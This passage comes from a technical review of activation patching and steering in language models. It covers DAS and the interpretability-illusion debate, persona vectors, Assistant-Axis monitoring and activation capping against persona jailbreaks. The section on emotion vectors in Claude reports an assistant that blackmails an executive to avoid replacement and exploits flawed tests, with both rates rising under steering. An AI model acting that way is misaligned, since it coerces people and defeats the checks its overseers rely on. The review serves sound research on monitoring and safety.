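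They saw a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in a feedforward layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's null part or patched all the hidden units. A well-known method for editing facts changes the weights of one feedforward layer. In layers 20 to 35, they closely matched this method's edits by intervening on a single direction, which again did almost nothing without its null part. This could explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

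### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the null-part test to (0, 0, 1), the plainly sound direction in the three-unit network. The output depends only on twice the second unit plus the third, so adding a vector such as (0, −1, 2) doesn't change it. The sound direction therefore splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the state by 4 × 0.2 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16). The output is then 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the sound direction would be an illusion too.

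The example is a valid objection to the test, though it depends on whether the remainder, which has length 0.45 here, is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale it, and they expect that to make the apparent illusion worse. In this network it does the opposite, because patching along the rescaled remainder gives an output of exactly 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is higher than the sound direction's 1.8. The test therefore cannot identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. Calling one of them sound assumes that the individual units are meaningful parts.

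Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and that this variation need not avoid the null space of later computations. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a component in that null space, which they regard as an ordinary fact of geometry. If the effect proved real in language models, they would count it as evidence of latent causal structure.

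They also dispute the experiments. They interpret the feedforward result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They add that the logit-difference measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50%, though the change is too small to notice. For facts, the team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model return the other answer in that pair.

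The criticism of the factual experiment is strong. The criticism of the measure applies less well to GPT-2, because the model's average preference there was far from even, at about 33 to 1. A 46.7% drop in the logit difference lowers those odds to roughly 6 or 7 to 1, a real change even if it seldom reverses the answer. In their own run, Wu and colleagues found nearly the same accuracies as Makelov and colleagues, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward part. Both teams therefore agree that the feedforward part carries little of this information in normal use, but they disagree about what to call a direction there that still changes the output.

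*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test detectors for this problem without settling that question. The researchers modify real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts. Because they built the pathways, they know which interventions work through them and can score each detector against that knowledge.

### The whole activation as a reference

The most convincing result in the GPT-2 table is the −8% for copying the whole feedforward activation, because it does not depend on splitting a direction into parts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) bases a general test on this comparison. Copying the whole activation involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that location, so it measures what the network itself passes on from there.

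Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation, taken halfway between the two runs. To first order, meaning that the score responds in proportion to small changes, patching along a unit vector d changes the score by

(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

and patching the whole activation changes it by wᵀΔ. For any complete set of directions at right angles to one another, the individual effects add up to wᵀΔ. In the three-unit network this is exact. The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) change the output by +4, −4 and +4, and the whole state changes it by 4.

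If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the effects of the remaining parts must add up to a negative number. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), which raises the score by 1.207. The remaining part of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), which lowers the score by 0.207. The two inputs' activations have the same second coordinate, but the patch changes it, and the rest of Δ would have cancelled that change.

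The largest effect that a single direction can have, relative to the whole, depends on the angle θ between w and Δ:

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the three-unit network θ is about 72°, so the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of the whole activation. Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 9.3, which neither input would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the output of the last layer, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7°. At that angle, by the formula, a single direction could have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

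### Why training inflates the effect

Training with an objective that rewards larger effects favours directions that have a larger effect than copying the whole activation. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after it is more probable than it was on the source prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in fourteen models, at the last layer's output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. In 1,124 cases, they found at least one direction that could exceed this effect. Training with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of those cases, with median effects between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of changing the prompt, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to a squared error with the effect of changing the prompt as its target. From the same starting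 points, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

The excess remains on new prompts. On held-out sentence templates of the kind used with GPT-2, cross-entropy exceeded the whole effect in all 13 cases with two names, because the same shift raises the score for every name.

In the middle layers, copying the activation at one token usually has only part of the effect of changing the prompt, so the researchers measured the effect of copying separately at each place. In six models with up to 1 billion parameters, copying only the subspace found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. These are some of the results for a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished" in Qwen2.5 0.5B, as fractions of the effect of changing the prompt.

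| Place | Trained direction | Whole activation | Trained direction, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Output of the last layer | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

For the middle layers, the third column accounts for joint effects between places. It gives either the effect of patching the place alone or the effect this adds when one other part of the sentence is also patched, whichever is larger.

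The last column shows how some of the excess arises. The researchers fixed all later attention weights at their values from the base run, so the patch could no longer change how much one token attends to another. At "cherished", this removed 89% of the trained direction's effect. Patching that direction had made the last token attend more to "cherished", while copying the whole activation hardly increased this attention. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04, and fixing attention removed three quarters of their total.

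Directions computed from activations alone are not trained to have a larger effect. If every pair differs along the same line, the difference of means points along Δ, so patching along it copies all of Δ and has the same effect as patching the whole activation. In the middle layers, excluding one task where the comparison doesn't apply, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole activation, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between those two had 2.11 times the effect without any training. The excess therefore comes from combining how the inputs differ with what the output responds to, and training for a larger effect finds that combination.

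This affects how to interpret some published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole activation, depending on model size. The released code swapped two position arguments, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error, the difference of means and linear probes scored nearly as high as copying the whole activation, and DAS still scored higher. DAS's lead therefore does not show that it locates concepts better.

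The comparison can miss a misleading direction and cast doubt on a sound one. The misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not expose it. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues consider sound, has an effect 17 percentage points larger than that of the whole activation. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a given place, not whether the direction is the right one. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patching in models without instruction tuning, so their numbers do not carry over directly to adding a steering vector to a chat model.

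### Whether steering moves the meaning or the letter

Copying the whole activation also copies every confound. If the source prompts are longer as well as more honest, both the reference and the difference of means include length. Finding out whether length or honesty matters requires a test that separates them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for answer letters.

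The experiment used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The steering vectors came from contrastive activation addition, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Each vector was computed from activations recorded just before the answer on up to 2,048 matched pairs. The test then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only what the letters meant, using up to 512 new pairs per vector.

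Suppose a vector points from taboo to expected, and the test now uses A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the vector moves the model towards the meaning "expected", A should become more likely relative to B. If it moves the model towards C, the letter that used to mean "expected", C should become more likely relative to A. Gao and colleagues measured both changes in log probability and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The table shows averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and all three pairs of labels.

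| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Change following the letter | Change following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so a researcher who tested only that arrangement would see a large success. Under every other arrangement, the results matched the explanation based on the letter.

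We can also use the table to roughly estimate how much letters and meaning each contributed. Suppose the vector has a fixed effect on each, and the two effects add. Averaging over all six arrangements cancels the effect of meaning in the middle column and the effect of letters in the last. This leaves 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for meaning, which sum to 4.62, almost exactly the original 4.63. So a little over three quarters of the apparent success came from the letter. The vector did carry some meaning, but much less than the first row suggests.

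A second test also varied the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) and the order of the rows, for 108 combinations. The effect followed the symbol's place in its alphabet or number sequence more than its row in all four models, and more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. The effect was much weaker with new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. Confusion about the new arrangements is unlikely to explain the findings, because the overall result held on 309 pairs that the unsteered models answered correctly with all six letter arrangements.

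Gao and colleagues then located the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. They computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits, used SVD to find the 4 to 16 directions to which those logits were most sensitive, and split the vector into the part inside that subspace and the rest. The part inside had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. Deleting the part inside made the already small meaning effect smaller rather than larger.

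The letter effect fell by 98% when the team recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options. The effect on meaning stayed close to zero, so recording earlier removed nearly all of the confound but did not produce a useful vector.

These results probably overstate the problem for vectors added in the middle layers. The main test used layers about three quarters of the way through each model. When vectors of matched length were added at half depth, meaning had about twice the effect of the letter, and the letter had the larger effect only at deeper layers. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, meaning had the larger effect under all five new arrangements. That test used middle layers for three of the four models, though the task, pairs and strength also differed. On a test of logical entailment at the deeper layers, the letter had the larger effect on average,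 again with Qwen as the exception.

Balancing the letters before extraction partly solves this problem. Gao and colleagues extracted one vector under each of the six arrangements, averaged them and rescaled the average to the original length. Meaning then had a larger effect than the letter in three of the four models, but the letter still had a slightly larger effect in Mistral. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model answered with the label words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Yu and colleagues similarly average the activation differences over both orders of the options when they compare answer letters.

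The same vector can also affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models, and three language models rated the written replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector greatly raised the probability of the refusing option but did not increase refusal in the written replies (−0.13 points, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in the written replies by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both tests. The two tests used different steering strengths, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. The ratings seem reliable, since their correlation with human scores was 0.93 on 180 replies.

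### A testing procedure

These steps use prompts that played no part in finding the subspace:

1. Patch the subspace's component from source prompts into base prompts, at the layer and token where it will be used. The residual stream is the safest place. Repeat with random directions drawn from the spread of real activations, since arbitrary random directions are too easy to beat.
2. Copy the whole activation at the same place and compare. If the subspace has a larger effect, attribute the excess to the choice of direction. If the whole activation has no effect, do not conclude that the model uses the concept there.
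3. Patch everything except the subspace. If this changes the behaviour as much as the subspace does, the model also carries the relevant information elsewhere.
4. For a trained direction, compare its effect with that of the difference of means, and repeat the patch with attention held fixed.
5. Keep the direction and strength fixed and change the letters, symbols and order of the answers, after checking that the unsteered model understands each new arrangement. For other suspected confounds, such as length, build test prompts in which the confound and the concept point in opposite directions.
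6. Steer the model in free text and score the behaviour there, with separate tests for effects on unrelated behaviours.

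## Reading and steering with the subspace

A researcher can use a subspace to monitor a model or steer its output. Monitoring requires readings that mean the same thing on text unlike the contrastive prompts, and a record of their normal values. Steering works only if the direction affects the output and the change is small enough that the model still writes sensible text.

### Reading character traits

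Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying contrastive extraction to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait, then under instructions to suppress it, and the persona vector is the difference between the two mean activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted how fine-tuning on a narrow dataset would shift a model's personality.

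The reading for a reply is the average of wᵀh over its tokens. It depends on the topic as well as the trait, so it has to be compared with a baseline. To screen training data, for example, one can subtract the reading for the model's own answer to the same question. Suppose the answers in a dataset average 7 on the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers average 6.5, training on the data should change the trait little. If they average 2, the dataset is worth checking more closely.

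A vector from one version of a model can still work in another, but its effect may change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for evil at 14 points during a base model's training and added each to a finished chat model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same coefficient. The vector from 210 billion training tokens raised the judged trait score by 2.8 points, which could be chance. The vector from 6 trillion tokens raised it by 19.9 points, but the one from 13.1 trillion raised it by only 7.0. A monitor's threshold should therefore be set again after further training.

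In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, and another language model filtered out those that did not take on the role. The axis is the mean activation for the default assistant minus the mean of the vectors for fully played roles. At each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction of variation among roles.

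The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but fell during therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variance in how much that reading changed from the previous reply. The model's position on the axis therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written and can recover when the subject changes.

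A low reading is a good reason to inspect a conversation but weak grounds for blocking it, because it does not necessarily mean harmful behaviour. When the team assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, the correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

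### Four ways to move an activation

Let w and u be perpendicular unit vectors, where w is a concept direction. The table shows the results of applying four operations to two activations, with w as the first axis and u as the second. P projects onto the plane spanned by w and u.

| Operation | Formula for the new activation | (−3, 4) becomes | (3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector, α = 4 | h + αw | (1, 4) | (7, 4) |
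| Move halfway to a target, s = 5 and λ = 0.5 | h + λ(s − wᵀh)w | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Apply a minimum, τ = 1 | h − min(wᵀh − τ, 0)w | (1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Rotate to an angle, θ ≈ 37° | h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ w + sin θ u) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

The first three have the same effect on an activation that lacks the concept, but they differ when the activation already has it. Addition pushes it further, the move towards a target adjusts it slightly, and the minimum leaves it unchanged.

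Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether this selectivity helps. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling them to be dishonest or dismissive. They then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. Besides plain addition, they tried two methods that change a token only if its coordinate ρ = wᵀh is below m, the decision boundary of a logistic regression. One moves the coordinate all the way to a target s. The other, mirroring, changes it to

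ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

At α = 1 this reflects the coordinate across the boundary, and at α = 0.5 it moves the coordinate to the boundary, which is the same as applying a minimum of m.

All three methods raised Llama's honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with similar coherence. But addition lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at its best setting, and produced the most repetition in long conversations. Mirroring preserved general ability best. Moving to a target also preserved it, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, ordinary text often has coordinates near or below the boundary. Suppose m = 0, s = 5 and a neutral token has a coordinate of −0.1. The target method moves it to 5, but full mirroring moves it only to 0.1.

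Herbster and colleagues also tried the selective methods on other kinds of dishonesty in Llama, using the honesty benchmark MASK and *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors deceive their crewmates. In the game, the researchers steered only the impostors.

| Test | No steering | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
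| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The same honesty vector worked in settings quite unlike its training prompts. These tests did not include plain addition, so they don't show that selectivity caused the gains. The target method also reduced Llama's general ability, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse.

Moving activations in a straight line can fail if the model represents a quantity along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined activations that encode a model's estimate of a distribution's mean. Moving them from 300 towards 700 along the difference-of-means direction produced predictions centred on 500, but with too large a spread. Following the curve kept the spread close to the correct value.

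### Rotation within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, proposed rotating activations because modern models rescale them before each attention and feedforward block. Rescaling removes most of the effect of an activation's length, so later computation depends mainly on its direction. Rotation changes the direction but not the length, and specifying an angle avoids having to find a suitable coefficient for each layer.

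*Angular Steering* describes addition and removal as special cases of rotation. This is true, after rescaling, if the rotation is in the plane containing both the direction w and the activation h, but that plane depends on the activation. Angular steering uses one fixed plane, so it can't raise the coordinate along w above ‖Ph‖, the length of h's projection onto that plane. For example, if an activation of length 100 has a component of length 2 in the plane, no angle can give a coordinate above 2.

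This may be why rotation did badly in some later comparisons. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, it scored 18 to 27 out of 100 for emotions, hardly better than the unsteered models' 17 to 23, while adding the difference of means scored 59 to 79. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points from rotation. It attributes this to sending every activation to the same angle, as in the table above, where two opposite coordinates both become 4. Both papers promote other methods, and Vu and Nguyen developed their rotation method mainly for refusal, where a fixed angle may be more suitable.

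### Limiting drift from the default character

Lu and colleagues keep models close to their default character by setting a minimum for the activations' projection onto the Assistant Axis, a method they call activation capping. They collected projections from 912,000 replies and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the minimum. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average default reply also lies near this value, so the minimum raises many ordinary activations as well as extreme ones.

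Capping had a useful effect only when applied at several layers together (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). The team tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, in this case by telling it to adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Before capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35%. The team also used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

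In one simulated conversation, the unmodified Llama drifted along the axis as a distressed user became attached to it, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples are encouraging, but the users were simulated and none of the models was a frontier model.

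### Steering strength

The effect of adding a vector depends on the activation's length. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of length 20 by 27°, but one of length 200 by only 3°. Activations usually grow longer in later layers, and their lengths differ between models. For this reason, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested coefficients up to 5,000 in Gemma but only up to 500 in Qwen.

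Many researchers therefore report relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of activations at that layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steered fiction between calm and stormy weather, tried eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. High strengths in the middle layers changed the weather in the text most but also made the text less coherent. Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm, so each needs its own tuning. The per-token scaling in contrastive covariance steering also stops unusually short activations from turning too far.

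The best coefficient also depends on how many pairs produced the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher ones. Noise helps explain this, because the same coefficient adds a longer and noisier vector when there are few pairs. For example, if the accidental part of a single difference is five times as long as the systematic part, a vector from ten pairs is about 1.9 times as long as the systematic part, and one from 250 pairs is about 1.05 times as long.

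*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model of what happens as steering strength increases. Each token's score changes at a constant rate, for example 2 for "joyful", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "table", and a token's probability depends on its score relative to the other tokens' scores.

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
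| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The total probability of the two words about joy rises along an S-shaped curve. But "happy" rises and then falls, because the fastest-growing token eventually takes nearly all the probability. Somewhere before that point, the concept is common and several words are still likely.

In real models, when α is very large, h + αv points almost exactly along v, and the final rescaling removes its length. The output then depends on v and hardly at all on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models and found the S-shaped curve in most cases. The exceptions included settings where punctuation became the most probable token and the text degenerated.

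They also measured the models' average prediction error on a million tokens of web text. It was lowest near zero steering strength, rose in both directions and levelled off at the extremes. In the theory, the increase in error at small strengths grows with the square of the strength, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error and any change can only increase it. Steering can still improve a model's performance on a particular task.

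Coherence can collapse quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B. All 313 replies passed a coherence threshold at a strength of 1, but only 63 passed at 3 and only four at 5. A low rate of harmful replies at high strength can therefore be a result of incoherence rather than improved safety.

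Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest steering strength at which the text remains sound, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a fixed limit on quality loss. Herbster and colleagues similarly maximised the trait among settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The prompts used for tuning should not reappear in the test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* split its questions in half to prevent this, but different random splits left 12% to 15% of the test questions in the tuning data.

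*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that reducing the steering strength as the model writes makes the text less repetitive. Reducing the strength this way suits reasoning tasks, where steering may only need to start the model on a different approach.

### How strongly models respond to different directions

Researchers have used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B to compare difference-of-means directions with random directions and with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct each activation from a few learned features. The difference-of-means directions separated English from Mandarin, Python from Haskell, and male from female, with 30 matched prompts on each side. The researchers rotated the last token's activation at an early layer by increasing angles, kept its length constant, and measured how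 much the activation near the end of the model changed.

At small angles, the later layers barely responded to any direction. They began responding to a difference of means at a much smaller angle than to a random direction. Sparse-autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions. The pattern was the same when the researchers added vectors without fixing the length, started at a later layer or measured the change in the output probabilities. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin in the output peaked at about 80% after a turn of about 20°.

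A very small steering strength may therefore fail even when the direction is good. Random vectors of the same length are also a useful control, because any vector will disrupt the model if it is long enough. The random directions here were differences between activations on ordinary web texts rather than arbitrary noise. The results are preliminary and cover only three broad contrasts. Adding a difference of means also moves an activation towards a region that real text occupies, which could explain the strong response even if the model doesn't use that exact direction.

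### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues used their emotion vectors to read Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and to steer the model. For each vector, they averaged activations from the 50th token onwards in 1,200 stories, twelve on each of 100 topics. They then centred the vectors and filtered them with neutral text, as described earlier.

To check that the readings depended on more than emotional words, the researchers changed a single number in otherwise identical messages. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller instead of 1,000 mg, the reading for terror rose in the later layers. On eight prompts, readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the last token before it and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message, so a monitor can get some warning before the model writes anything.

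The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment rather than a lasting state. The researchers also trained a probe to find a speaker's persistent emotion. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. But the natural documents with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion, so the probe may have learned quirks of its training dialogues.

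To test steering, they used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The table shows one scenario of each kind, at a relative strength of 0.05.

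| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Exploited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |

Steering towards either happy or sad reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate declined. At 0.1 the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company, which did not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall while behaviour gets worse. In the programming example the researchers describe, the model steered towards desperation exploited the tests, but its text showed no sign of emotion.

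In another experiment, they added 35 emotion vectors to the activations on descriptions of activities and asked the model which activities it preferred. Emotions whose readings had predicted the model's preferences also tended to change those preferences when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85. The relative strength was 0.5, ten times that in the table, but the steering was applied only to the tokens describing the steered activities. Steering strengths are hard to interpret without knowing which tokens and layers they apply to.

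### When to use a prompt

A written instruction is the better first choice for making a model discuss a topic or adopt a style. It doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it beat steering on AxBench and in the larger MAXBENCH models. Steering is more useful when someone else controls the instructions, as in the tests with dishonest system prompts. It may also help in long conversations, where contrastive covariance steering maintained a concept better than a prompt did, though the text was less fluent.

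### What to record

Another person can judge a result only if they can reproduce the intervention and see the settings that failed. The record should include:

- The exact model version, contrastive pairs, extraction method and saved vector, along with any offset.
- The formula for the intervention, and the layers and tokens where it applied.
- The vector's length, the average activation length at each layer, and both the raw and relative strength.
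- Results at every strength tested, the rule for choosing among them, and the prompts used for that choice.
- Results for the unsteered model, a written instruction, and several random vectors of the same length.
- Scores for the target behaviour and for coherence, the judge's instructions, and a random sample of complete replies, including degraded ones.
- For a monitor, the range of readings on ordinary text, the threshold, and the rates of false alarms and missed cases on text from a new source.

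## Side effects on other behaviours

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model along difference-of-means directions at five strengths, and another model scored every reply from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Each of these also significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

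A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in these effects. Many directions made replies more elaborate or more terse, so initiative, depth of explanation and conciseness changed together. Other side effects are harder to predict. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of 18 datasets, steering on hallucination shifted political views anywhere from 25% rightward to 28% leftward, depending on the model.

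### Overlap between two subspaces

One possible cause is that two behaviours share directions. The average squared cosine of the principal angles, introduced earlier, measures how much their subspaces overlap.

Suppose one plane contains the first and second axes of the activation space, and another contains the first and third. They share one axis and are otherwise orthogonal, so the principal angles are 0° and 90° and the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions overlap by 2/4,096 on average, or about 0.0005.

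Two pairs of subspaces can have the same average overlap but different worst-case interference. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap of 0.5. Two planes whose principal angles are both 45° have the same overlap, but no direction in one lies entirely within the other. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses the smallest principal angle to measure the worst interference between two concepts. This angle is worth reporting along with the overlap.

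### Removing one subspace and measuring the rest

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided refusal and sycophancy into categories. The sycophancy categories were geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion.

The team measured each effect by the decision margin, which is the log probability of a fixed label for the target behaviour minus the log probability of a label for the alternative. They took the paired differences at the last token, centred them, pooled them across categories, and ran PCA. They chose the two principal components whose coordinates correlated most with the margin and called their span the decision subspace. They projected this subspace out of the differences, then ran PCA again to get a plane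 for each category.

Every category ends in the same choice between two labels, which could make all the planes look alike. To control for this, the decision subspace was removed. On the refusal data, the average overlap then fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama 3 8B but rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B (0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral 7B (0.30 to 0.33), so the shared decision was inflating the overlap only in Llama.

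To measure side effects, the team removed one category's plane from the activations and recorded the change in margin on test prompts from every category. The table shows the results for sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B at the eighth layer from the output. Negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Subject of the questions | Geography plane removed | History plane removed | Maths plane removed | Science plane removed | Opinion plane removed |
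|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.29 | −2.57 | −3.73 | +0.14 | −7.55 |
| History | +1.01 | −3.06 | −3.84 | −0.20 | −7.82 |
| Maths | +1.41 | −2.48 | −3.72 | +0.25 | −7.41 |
| Science | +1.24 | −2.40 | −3.15 | +0.40 | −7.13 |
| Opinion | +2.31 | −1.69 | −2.27 | +1.72 | −8.28 |

The effects are strongly asymmetric. The maths and science planes overlap more than any other pair, at 0.84. Removing the maths plane lowers the margin on science questions by 3.15, which divides the odds of the sycophantic label by about 23, but removing the science plane slightly raises the margin on maths questions.

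Each column is also nearly constant, so the effect depends much more on which plane the team removed than on the question's subject. The team removed the planes without an offset, which could produce this pattern. If a coordinate is usually 21 on sycophantic prompts and 19 on the others, removal shifts every prompt by about 20, ten times the difference between the two groups. Ordinary steering would add a chosen amount, perhaps 2. All the categories also share the same two labels, so a plane that affects the model's general preference for one label would change every margin.

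Centring the differences may explain why removing a category's own plane sometimes increased sycophancy, because it discards the mean difference between the two sides.

These categories are subjects on which the model may show a single behaviour. Someone who reduces sycophancy about geography would usually welcome a reduction for history too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a behaviour is hard to change for one subject alone than that changing it affects unrelated behaviours. The margins also don't show how often the model's written answers would change.

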